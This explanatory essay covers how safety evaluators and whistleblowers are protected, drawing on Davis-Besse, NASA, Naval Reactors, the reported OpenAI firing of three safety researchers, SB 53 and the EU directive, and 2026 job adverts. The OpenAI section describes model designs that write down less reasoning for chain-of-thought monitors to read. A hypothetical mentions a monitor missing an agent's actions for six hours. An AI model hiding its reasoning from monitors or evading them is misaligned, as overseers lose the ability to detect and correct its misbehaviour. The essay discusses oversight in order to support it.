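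During maintenance in 2000, workers had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, which suggested that the acid was dissolving steel. The NRC's inspector general later found that agency staff at the plant had seen a report about the deposits but had not recognised how serious they were. The inspectors had access and independence, but they lacked the specific knowledge needed to identify the problem from a photograph.

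The NRC then had a second chance. By 2001, inspections at other plants had found cracks that could cause this kind of leak, and the agency wanted the plants most at risk to check for them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner asked to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism and defended the agency's technical judgement. If the inspector general was right, the NRC demanded the same kind of proof that shuttle managers demanded of their engineers in 2003, although it had no launch schedule to keep. An inspection would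 have supplied that proof, but the plant had to be shut down for the inspection, and the NRC was reluctant to order a shutdown.

Rotation wouldn't have helped much, since a new inspector might also have missed what the rust meant. As another safeguard against familiarity, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues review their findings from time to time. This might have helped at Davis-Besse if a corrosion specialist had looked at the photograph.

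### Where the authority worked

The Columbia investigators also looked for organisations that had managed similar dangers well. They chose the US Navy's submarine safety programme, its nuclear propulsion programme (Naval Reactors) and the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that checks rockets for the Air Force.

In both Navy programmes, the people who set and waive technical requirements are funded separately from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. A submarine programme manager can't relax a safety requirement unless two other organisations agree, one with final authority over the requirements and one that verifies compliance. Naval Reactors keeps a written history of the reasons for every technical requirement, and its director serves for at least eight years. The programme asks for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to look for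 weaknesses itself.

The Aerospace Corporation examines each rocket from design to launch and sends the Air Force a formal letter after verifying that the rocket is ready. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it didn't have to rely on the builder's analysis.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that Naval Reactors had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation checked had a 2.9% probability of failure, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The Board credits the checks with significantly reducing engineering errors, but the two groups of rockets may have differed in design, age and budget. The Board picked these organisations because they had succeeded, and it did not look for failed ones with the same structure.

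Four conditions appear repeatedly in these cases, some with more support than others. Technical competence has the broadest support. NASA's safety staff and the inspectors at Davis-Besse lacked it when they needed it, while the Aerospace Corporation had plenty. Boeing's employees also had it, but it didn't protect them from pressure.

The NASA and Boeing cases support a separate budget as the remedy for that pressure, but Davis-Besse shows that it isn't enough. The NRC didn't depend on the plant's owner for its inspectors' pay, yet it still gave great weight to the owner's costs.

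Only direct access to the top of the organization has statistical support. That evidence comes from banks, and the most striking estimate depends on seven risk officers. NASA in 2006 is a useful example, but the chief engineer and the head of safety were overruled.

The case for recording overrulings rests mostly on reasoning and a few examples, such as Griffin's decision and the Navy's written histories. But keeping such a record is the cheapest of the four, so an organisation doesn't need much evidence to justify trying it.

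Investigators look for flaws in organisations that have had accidents. Many other organisations may have the same flaws and never be investigated, so these cases can show how authority fails but not how often. The four industries also know far more than AI developers do about how their systems break. A corrosion specialist can calculate how long a steel lid will last, but an AI evaluator often can't say whether a two-week delay would avert 0.1% or 10% of the risk, figures on either side of the 4% threshold.

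An AI company could improve on this evidence by logging every request to stop work, who decided on it, and what the later inspection or retest found. If 18 of an evaluator's 20 requests led engineers to a real fault, her managers would have good reason to take the next one seriously.

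## What protects people who report unwelcome findings?

An evaluator who has made 18 good calls out of 20 can still lose her job over the next one. A manager who wants to get rid of her can leave out her findings and say that he is reorganising the department or that she broke a confidentiality rule, and either may be true. Someone who handles secrets and talks to outsiders every day has many chances to break such a rule.

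### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

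The three researchers worried that new designs might let models reason for longer while writing down less. Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour, and the researchers wanted people to remain able to follow it.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. In August, Balesni and several colleagues proposed that AI companies agree to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after removing company secrets and, he says, getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him.

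Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Wang, Korbak and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

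Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the article. The three researchers say they never shared such information with anyone outside the company.

### Agreed, disputed and unknown

The dispute is about why OpenAI fired Korbak and his colleagues. Nobody disputes that his job included talking to METR, or that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt.

OpenAI says the researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. In an October 9 statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, it referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, but didn't describe the breach. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

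Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her this access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

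OpenAI has described the role of outside evaluators in the firings in different ways. On October 1, The Standard reported that the alleged violations included work involving an external evaluator. A week later, OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. These statements can all be true if contact with METR was one part of the case against the fired employees.

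Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or whether other employees did the same and kept their jobs. The leaked technique was the kind of design the researchers had been campaigning against, so an honest search for the leaker and an attempt to get rid of critics would both have led to them. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was only a "badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

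Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report about two other employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would put the release dates at risk.

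The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four organisations that reached agreements with the company in November. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is unlikely to establish why the three lost their jobs, because the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair competition.

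### What may a liaison share?

Whichever account is right, an employee who deals with outside evaluators needs written rules on what she may tell them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It also says employees may always report concerns to government bodies without telling the company first. But it doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an employee who works with them can't tell from the policy what she may share or how.

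OpenAI may have had other rules for the METR inquiry. In their letter, the researchers said the company was developing its policies while the investigation was under way. They asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Anthropic's October agreement with METR sets out some rules of this kind. Under it, employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models.

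Even a good list leaves difficult cases. Suppose an evaluator asks why a monitor missed an agent's actions for six hours, and answering truthfully would reveal something about the model's design. The liaison should be able to ask a named person whether she may answer, and that person should have to reply in writing within a day. The rules should also name the people she may talk to and provide an approved channel that saves the messages. The company should not be able to discipline her later for following a written answer.

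With rules like these, Korbak could have shown that he had permission, or OpenAI could have shown which rule he broke. The rules would also help employees who had nothing to do with the leak. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which could weaken the new assessments at OpenAI even if the company had good reasons to fire him.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, where he checked that it followed the financial regulator's rules. In February 2009, he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board in 2004 that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him later in 2004. Moore said his replacement was a sales manager who had never managed risk.

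HBOS said it had reorganised its risk departments and no longer needed Moore's post. It had the accounting firm KPMG investigate his allegations, and maintained that they had no merit. The regulator accepted KPMG's conclusions, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it had a valuable client to lose. Moore brought a claim under Britain's whistleblowing law, and HBOS settled it on terms that included a gag clause. The public therefore heard little about his warning until after the bank's near-collapse in 2008.

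Crosby denied the allegations but resigned as deputy chairman of the regulator the day after they became public.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in a 2013 report on the bank's failure, supported Moore's view that its risk function was weak. It found that the function had low status, and that successive heads of risk lacked experience and knew their best career prospects lay elsewhere in the bank. The collapse doesn't prove that Moore was right about everything, or show why Crosby dismissed him. The bank's largest losses came from lending to companies, while Moore had been most concerned with how it sold products to the public.

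### How common is retaliation?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee said the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities.

These are the employees' own claims, from at most a few dozen cases. More importantly, the sample includes only alleged frauds that became public and led to a serious lawsuit, so it leaves out employees whose managers listened to a warning and fixed the problem.

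Suppose that 1,000 employees report a problem. Companies deal with 900 of the reports internally and punish 5% of the people who made them. The other 100 cases become public scandals, and 82% of those employees suffer retaliation. The overall share is:

(900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.82) / 1,000 = 12.7%

With these invented numbers, a study of the scandals would find a rate more than six times the true one. The sample could also miss retaliation, because a company that fires an employee early enough may keep the problem secret. So the 82% is a good warning to someone about to expose a fraud publicly, but it is weak evidence about the risk of handing an ordinary test report to a manager.

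The study also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to rewards. Many health-care frauds cheat the government, and American law gives people who expose such frauds a share of the money recovered. California's new law for AI employees offers no such reward.

### Whom does California's law protect?

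The California Legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against "covered employees" for making certain reports, or having policies or contracts that prevent those reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include injuries caused by losing control of a model and harm from the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

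This definition almost certainly covers an internal evaluator who tests for such risks, and probably a security architect who protects the weights. An accountant who hears about a danger at lunch must instead rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. Smith (2026) calls this section the state's principal whistleblower law.

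Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's safety rules for frontier developers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right.

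Large developers can face penalties for not following their own safety frameworks, so an evaluator who reports a skipped test has a strong claim to protection. Her claim is weaker if the company ran every test and accepted a risk she considers reckless, because she would then have to show that she had reason to believe the danger was specific and catastrophic.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include METR or journalists, so Korbak's messages to METR would probably not qualify, even if he was describing a grave danger. His warnings to managers might qualify if they were specific enough.

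SB 53 doesn't mention contractors, so it may not protect a consultant or visiting evaluator. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have expressly covered contractors and unpaid advisers. A safe harbour could protect a consultant from a lawsuit, but the client could still end her contract.

OpenAI's own policy is broader. The company promises not to retaliate against anyone who provides services to it, but it also decides how to interpret that promise. Under the policy, safety concerns go to the compliance team, which can refer them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. The team can also decide that the right people have already considered the matter. It checks who made the decision and whether they had enough information, so it may not refer a concern from an evaluator who thinks informed people decided badly.

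### Proving retaliation in court

SB 53 helps employees most by shifting part of the burden of proof to the company. Suppose an evaluator reports a catastrophic danger in March, and the company fires her in April for using an unapproved messaging app. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. It could do so by showing that it had fired other people who used the app but had reported nothing. This would be much harder to prove if half her team used the app and only she was fired.

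A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial, and must consider whether the firing would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. The company can still fire the employee for conduct unrelated to the claim. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyer.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, according to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026). They must give the person who reported the danger monthly updates and send their directors and officers quarterly reports. But they don't have to share a report with a director or officer whom it accuses.

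### Europe and the federal bill

The AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act. These protections took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had already opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

The directive covers many people SB 53 leaves out, including contractors, subcontractors, former employees and job applicants. Once someone shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, her employer must prove that it acted for a different, justified reason. But an engineer in San Francisco who reports to Brussels may find it hard to use European employment law against an American employer.

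US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would let a worker who suffers retaliation seek her job back and twice her lost pay. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, for the AI Act | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
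| What they may report | Catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's frontier AI rules | A violation of the AI Act | A violation of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security flaw that could let someone steal the technology |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues who can investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress and managers |

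The federal bill would most help an evaluator whose company accepts a serious danger without breaking any law. It would protect her for reporting that the company failed to respond appropriately, and the danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Under the directive, a worker who goes public is protected only in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. An evaluator who goes straight to a newspaper may lose the protection she would have had if she had gone to a regulator.

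### When reporting is part of the job

Some American courts have given people less protection when reporting problems is part of their ordinary work. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo saying that a statement used to obtain a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He claimed his superiors then reassigned him and denied him a promotion. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution's free speech clause did not protect the memo, because he had written it as part of his job.

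The ruling concerns public employees' constitutional rights, so a tester at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need to rely on a whistleblower statute. Since 2012, federal law has protected civil servants who report wrongdoing in the normal course of their duties. But employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must provide extra proof of reprisal, which can make cases hardest to win for the people who report most often.

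The Constitution's free speech clause doesn't restrict private companies, but some courts have applied a similar "manager rule" to their employees. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director had warned her company that it might be breaking wage laws. A federal appeals court held that the law on retaliation did not protect her, because she had acted only within her role of advising the company.

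This rule exists because a compliance officer may write 50 warnings a year and, without some limit, could present almost any dismissal as punishment for one of them. But the rule also gives her a reason to threaten her employer or go to a regulator sooner, because quietly doing her job might leave her unprotected. In *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015), another appeals court refused to apply the rule to claims under the main federal law against workplace discrimination.

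Several laws protect people even when reporting problems is part of their job. Section 1102.5 applies whether or not reporting is among the employee's duties. SB 53 defines the people it protects by their responsibility for risk, so a court could hardly exclude them for doing that job. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), a nuclear industry case, an appeals court held that federal law protected a quality inspector who raised safety problems with his own employer, because inspectors couldn't do their work if they could lose their jobs for finding faults.

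In an important report, an evaluator can make her position clearer by naming the section of the safety framework that she believes the failure violates. "The monitor failed on 12 of 40 days" looks like a routine test result on its own. Naming the section makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know she was reporting a violation.

### Protection that doesn't need a court

Even a strong legal case may take years, and the evaluator needs an income in the meantime. Her contract may protect her sooner, if she can negotiate the protections before she has any findings to report.

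A fixed term of three years, for instance, means her manager can't let her go just because she wrote a harsh report. But fixed-term contracts usually let the employer dismiss someone for serious misconduct, and OpenAI says it dismissed its three researchers for that reason. The term protects her only if the contract defines misconduct narrowly, requires written reasons for dismissal, and lets someone outside her reporting line decide whether the company has proved misconduct.

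Another option is to require the board's consent for a dismissal. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, said in its 2015 guidelines that a bank's board or risk committee should approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer, and that the bank should disclose the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The chief executive then has to justify the dismissal to people who may have heard the officer's warnings. Telling the supervisor is a valuable further check because a board that trusts the chief executive completely may still agree.

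A board can't review every dismissal at a company with thousands of employees, but it could ask for written reasons before the company fires anyone who has escalated a serious finding in the past year or who works with outside evaluators. Had OpenAI's board done this, its safety committee would have seen the evidence before the 2 p.m. meetings rather than reading the researchers' letter a week later.

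Severance pay makes dismissal less costly for the evaluator and more costly for the company. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year, would need six months to find another job, and has $600,000 of company shares that she receives only if she stays for another year. Being fired would cost her:

$150,000 + $600,000 = $750,000

Six months' severance covers only a fifth of this loss, so an evaluator at an AI developer should ask to receive the shares as well as severance if the company dismisses her without proven misconduct.

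An evaluator's pay shouldn't depend on her silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI later said it would release former employees from restrictions on criticising it. An evaluator can reasonably agree to protect trade secrets, but her contract should leave her free to describe dangers to regulators and to say publicly that she disagreed with the company's decisions.

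The company can also pay for an independent lawyer whom employees may consult in private. Company lawyers represent the company, and few researchers will hire their own before they know they are in trouble. The company should pay through a fund set up so that managers don't learn who asked for advice, and the confidentiality rules must let employees show the lawyer what they need to. Such a lawyer could have told Korbak in August to get written permission for his Signal chats or to stop using them.

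## How do these positions compare for someone choosing one?

Severance and access to a lawyer make a job safer, but someone choosing between jobs also has to get hired, live on the salary and put up with the work. Job advertisements from 2026 show what employers were willing to pay and whom they wanted to hire, though not whom they hired.

### What employers advertised in 2026

Security architects usually need long experience. Citi's *Artificial Intelligence Security Architect, Director* (2026), posted on April 24, lists pay of $170,000 to $300,000 and asks for at least 15 years in cybersecurity, including five in security architecture focused on AI. Few people can have had five years of that work, since ChatGPT had been public for less than three and a half years. In June, Citi offered $141,440 to $212,160 for a less senior architect in Tampa. In January, the recruiter Robert Walters (2026)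 advertised a permanent architect's post in London banking at £100,000 to £110,000.

AI developers pay more for similar work. Anthropic's *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026), posted on June 8, offered $320,000 to $405,000 to someone with eight years' experience. This engineer examines designs, rates risks and recommends which to fix, accept or defer.

Internal evaluators can earn even more, and some can start with less experience. In June, Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* listed a salary of $320,000 to $485,000 for testing the AI system that investigates misuse of Claude, the company's model. Applicants needed programming skills and experience with language models, but six years in the software industry was only a preference. In September, OpenAI told applicants they didn't need safety experience for a job training and testing AI agents. But Anthropic's *Red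 Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), posted in July, required a public record of finding weaknesses, such as blog posts or published bug bounty reports.

Pay also rose during the year. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) offered $295,000 to $445,000 in February and $380,000 to $500,000 by November. Both advertisements also offered equity (shares in the company).

Non-profit evaluators have no shares to offer, but their salaries aren't necessarily lower. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed $250,000 to $450,000 in March. In August, METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* listed $328,000 to $579,000, more than Anthropic offered its risk engineer. According to METR's *Careers*, hiring may involve paid work tests, interviews and a paid in-person trial of about two days.

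Governments pay much less. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute offered £85,000 to £135,000 in its listing *Research Engineer, AISI*. For a job on its model transparency team, the institute wanted evidence of good work, such as publications or blog posts. Some posts also require vetting. The institute says ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires at least ten.

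Even this pay is generous for British public research. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) offered £45,505 to £51,241 in April, so the top of its range was only 60% of the bottom of the AI Security Institute's. The Turing post was permanent, but in August the same institute advertised a 12-month post at the same pay.

An independent consultant has no advertised salary. At the $1,500 a day in the invented shop contract, she would need 214 paid days to bring in $320,000. A year has about 260 weekdays, so after holidays she would have only a few weeks to find clients. If clients paid her for 120 days, she would bring in $180,000 before insurance, equipment and other costs, and she would have to charge nearly $2,700 a day to reach $320,000.

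| | In-house security architect | Internal AI evaluator | Member of an outside evaluation organisation | Government evaluator | Independent consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work | Reviews designs, chooses controls, advises teams | Builds and runs tests of models and safeguards | Tests several developers' models, writes reports | Tests models, advises officials | Tests clients' systems, writes reports, looks for clients |
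| Usual entry route | Eight to 15 years in security or software | Programming and machine learning; safety experience sometimes optional | Work tests and a short paid trial | Published work, plus vetting for some posts | An earlier security job and a reputation |
| Advertised pay, 2026 | Citi: $170,000–300,000 (April). Anthropic: $320,000–405,000 (June) | Anthropic: $320,000–485,000 (June). OpenAI: $380,000–500,000 plus equity (November) | METR: $250,000–450,000 (March) | AI Security Institute: £85,000–135,000 (April) | None; $180,000 for 120 days at an invented rate |
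| Job security | In the US, the employer can usually dismiss her without giving a reason | Same as the architect | Same in the US, and donations may fall | Permanent or fixed-term, depending on the post | Ends with each contract |
| Freedom to publish | Little, because findings help attackers | The company decides | Considerable, but developers can redact | Some, within secrecy rules and agreements with developers | Whatever the contract allows |
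| Restrictions on leaving | Confidentiality; a ban on joining competitors in some places | Confidentiality; loss of shares she hasn't yet received | Confidentiality; possibly a cooling-off period | Lasting secrecy; may need permission for some outside jobs | Confidentiality; possibly a ban on working for the client's rivals |

California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an evaluator in San Francisco may find it easier to leave than one in London. She may still stay if leaving means giving up shares she hasn't yet received.

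### What a title leaves out

The title "security architect" can cover very different jobs. In April, Anthropic's *Applied AI Architect, Security* (2026) listed $240,000 to $315,000 for an expert to answer large customers' questions about using Claude safely. Anthropic calls this a pre-sales role. It may suit someone who likes explaining security, but the architect would help the company win customers and wouldn't decide whether its products are ready.

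Citi's architect would set the security strategy for AI and coach the teams that build it, but the advertisement mentions no power to block a design. Neither does OpenAI's advertisement for a *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, which listed $325,000 plus equity in July. That person would estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain which dangers deserve priority. Either employer may grant more authority in its internal rules, so an applicant has to ask.

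In its advertisement for a risk engineer, Anthropic promises "a direct line to CISO-level decisions", so the engineer should at least get a hearing from the security chief. Its safeguards evaluator builds tests that must run before every change to the misuse-detection system, which suggests that a failed test can hold up a change, though not necessarily a model release. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* role, the evaluator tests models during training, early enough for a bad result to affect what the company does next.

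Some job adverts also describe the reporting line. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, advertised in March at $320,000 to $850,000, places the team in the company's policy organisation. Its managers probably have less at stake in a launch date than a head of product does. The AI Security Institute says in its *Research Engineer* advert that it has "direct lines to No. 10", the British prime minister's office. That could help an evaluator influence policy, but the prime minister can't simply overrule an American company's release manager.

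Job advertisements can also be out of date. In November, OpenAI was still describing its Preparedness team, despite the disputed report that it had been broken up. The team may well still exist, but an applicant should find out who her manager would be.

### The strain of bringing bad news

Employers evidently expect some friction. Anthropic wants its risk engineer to have "low ego and high empathy" and experience with difficult organisational politics. It prefers someone who has defended recommendations to executives when challenged.

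Resentment probably hurts an in-house architect most, because she has to keep working with the people she has annoyed. If she holds up a launch in March, she may need the same engineers to explain their next design in April. If they see her as a troublemaker, they may stop cooperating, as Milliken and colleagues suggest. A consultant can leave after delivering her report, though she may not be invited back.

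*The Breaker, the Priest, and the Philosopher*, an opinion essay, argues that security professionals trust people who have broken or defended real systems and often look down on auditors. The essay defends auditors, who learn a lot from seeing the same control fail in a dozen organisations. Still, an evaluator who has only checked other people's work may have to earn the engineers' respect, perhaps by helping them fix something.

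People in these positions are also overruled repeatedly. If decision-makers act on 30% of the findings that reach them, as in the invented organisation at the start, someone who brings them 40 findings a year will see 28 lead to nothing. Some of those decisions will be sensible. She may find them easier to accept if somebody explains the reasons, and much harder if she expects to take the blame for a later failure, as many of the security chiefs interviewed for *Cyber security and the Leviathan* did.

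Psychologists usually describe burnout as exhaustion, cynicism about one's work and a feeling of achieving little. Being constantly overruled could plausibly cause the last two. But neither Milliken and colleagues' interviews nor the interviews with security chiefs measured burnout, so they can't show how common it is or which of the five positions is worst for it. Boeing's survey of its FAA representatives is a closer comparison for someone with authority to refuse a signature, although the published results cover pressure, not burnout.

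An applicant can learn more about a particular job by asking how many people have held it in the past five years and why the last one left. Speaking to that person can also help.

### What automation leaves for people

Employers increasingly want testers who can automate testing. Anthropic's risk engineer would build tools that use Claude to sort incoming risks and watch for new ones as teams release software. Its red team engineer would write automated attacks that run continuously. The safeguards evaluator would also build tools that let policy experts write and run tests without an engineer's help.

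This takes over much of the repetitive work, but somebody has to check the results. Suppose an AI tool sorts 1,000 reports a week, of which 20 are serious. It correctly flags 95% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

20 × 0.95 = 19 serious reports flagged

980 × 0.05 = 49 harmless reports flagged

A person now reads 68 reports instead of 1,000, and only 28% of the 68 are serious. The tool also filtered out one serious report along with 931 harmless ones. If she checks 100 of the filtered-out reports at random, she has about an 11% chance of finding the serious one. She could improve the odds by first checking the kinds of report the tool has misclassified before, which requires knowing how the tool fails.

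Employers still advertise for people who can invent attacks that combine several weaknesses, decide whether a test resembles real abuse, judge how serious an ambiguous problem is, and persuade a team to fix it. Anthropic expects its risk engineer to bring executives a recommendation that "holds up under pointed questions".

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In August, METR wrote that its Time Horizon tests, which measure how long a task AI systems can complete, were close to saturation, meaning that the best models were succeeding at too many of the tasks for the tests to distinguish between them. METR was building a new version and had begun to measure how models tend to behave as well as what they can do. Someone who can design tests will therefore probably stay useful longer than someone who has learned to run the current ones.

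Automation may also make the job more frustrating. If software doubles the number of findings but the company has no more engineers to repair them, a smaller share will get fixed.

### Questions to ask before accepting

An applicant has the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and accepting it. She can ask five questions to find out how much authority the position really has.

A candidate can ask who last overruled someone in this role and whether the decision is on record. A good answer includes the date, the person who made the decision and the reason, even if the employer has to leave out the technical details. If the employer says it has never happened, that may be because the last holder never objected to anything.

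In its November advertisement, OpenAI reserves the right to change pay at any time based on individual performance, team or company results, or market conditions. Many employers have similar terms, but they matter more if the person who judges an evaluator's performance, and so can influence her pay, is also responsible for the risks she tests.

A candidate should ask whether whoever holds the position may go to the board without permission, and when somebody last did so. If nobody has used that right in three years, there may have been no need, or people may have been afraid to use it.

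A candidate can ask an employer what happened to its last serious finding. The employer can keep the finding secret and still say how long a risk owner took to respond and whether anyone retested the repair. If the company has dozens of products and the interviewer can't think of a serious finding, either the tests are weak or the results don't reach the interviewer.

If the risk owner can end an outside consultant's contract without anyone else's approval, the consultant may be able to use her access to the board only once.

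An applicant should ask her future manager and someone who has done the job the same questions. If the manager says the board is always available but the previous evaluator says she never met a director, the applicant should believe the evaluator until she sees evidence to the contrary. She should get any right she is counting on written into the offer, because the manager who promised it may leave.

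### Two invented offers

Suppose an evaluator has offers from two AI companies. The first would pay her $400,000 a year as "principal safety architect" to advise on every launch. She would report to the head of product, who would set her bonus and could dismiss her, and she would need his permission to write to the board. Nobody at the company can remember who last overruled someone in the role. The company says it "took on board" the last serious finding, but can't say whether anyone repaired the fault.

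The second company offers a three-year contract at $220,000, with the title "risk evaluator". The chief risk officer would set her pay but couldn't dismiss her without the consent of the board's risk committee. She would meet the committee every quarter and could write to its chair at any time. In May, the chief executive overruled her predecessor and signed a six-month risk acceptance. The company repaired the last serious fault in 19 days, and an outside tester confirmed the repair.

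If she mainly wants people to act on her findings, the second job is the better choice. The 19-day repair is better evidence that people would act than the line to the board is, because a committee can hear her findings every quarter and do nothing. The first job's one real advantage is that she would see designs early and could get small problems fixed informally. With a careful head of product she might achieve more there, but she would depend on his goodwill, and his successor might not share it.

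If she wants to publish, neither offer is good, since both companies would have to approve anything she wrote. An outside organisation such as METR would suit her better, despite the redactions. She could also ask the second company for the right to publish her methods without its confidential results.

The choice is less obvious if she needs a secure income. The second job would pay $660,000 over three years. The first would pay that much in:

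$660,000 / $400,000 = 1.65 years

If she lasted 20 months in the first job, she would earn as much as in three years at the second, and would then have 16 months to find other work before falling behind. So the first job is safer for someone who can live on $220,000 and save the rest. The second is safer for someone whose rent and family expenses would use up the larger salary, or who would struggle to find another job after a dismissal.

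Before turning down the first offer, she could ask the company to put every decision to overrule her in writing. This would take little effort, so if the company refuses, she should assume that it expects to overrule her often and doesn't want anyone to know.
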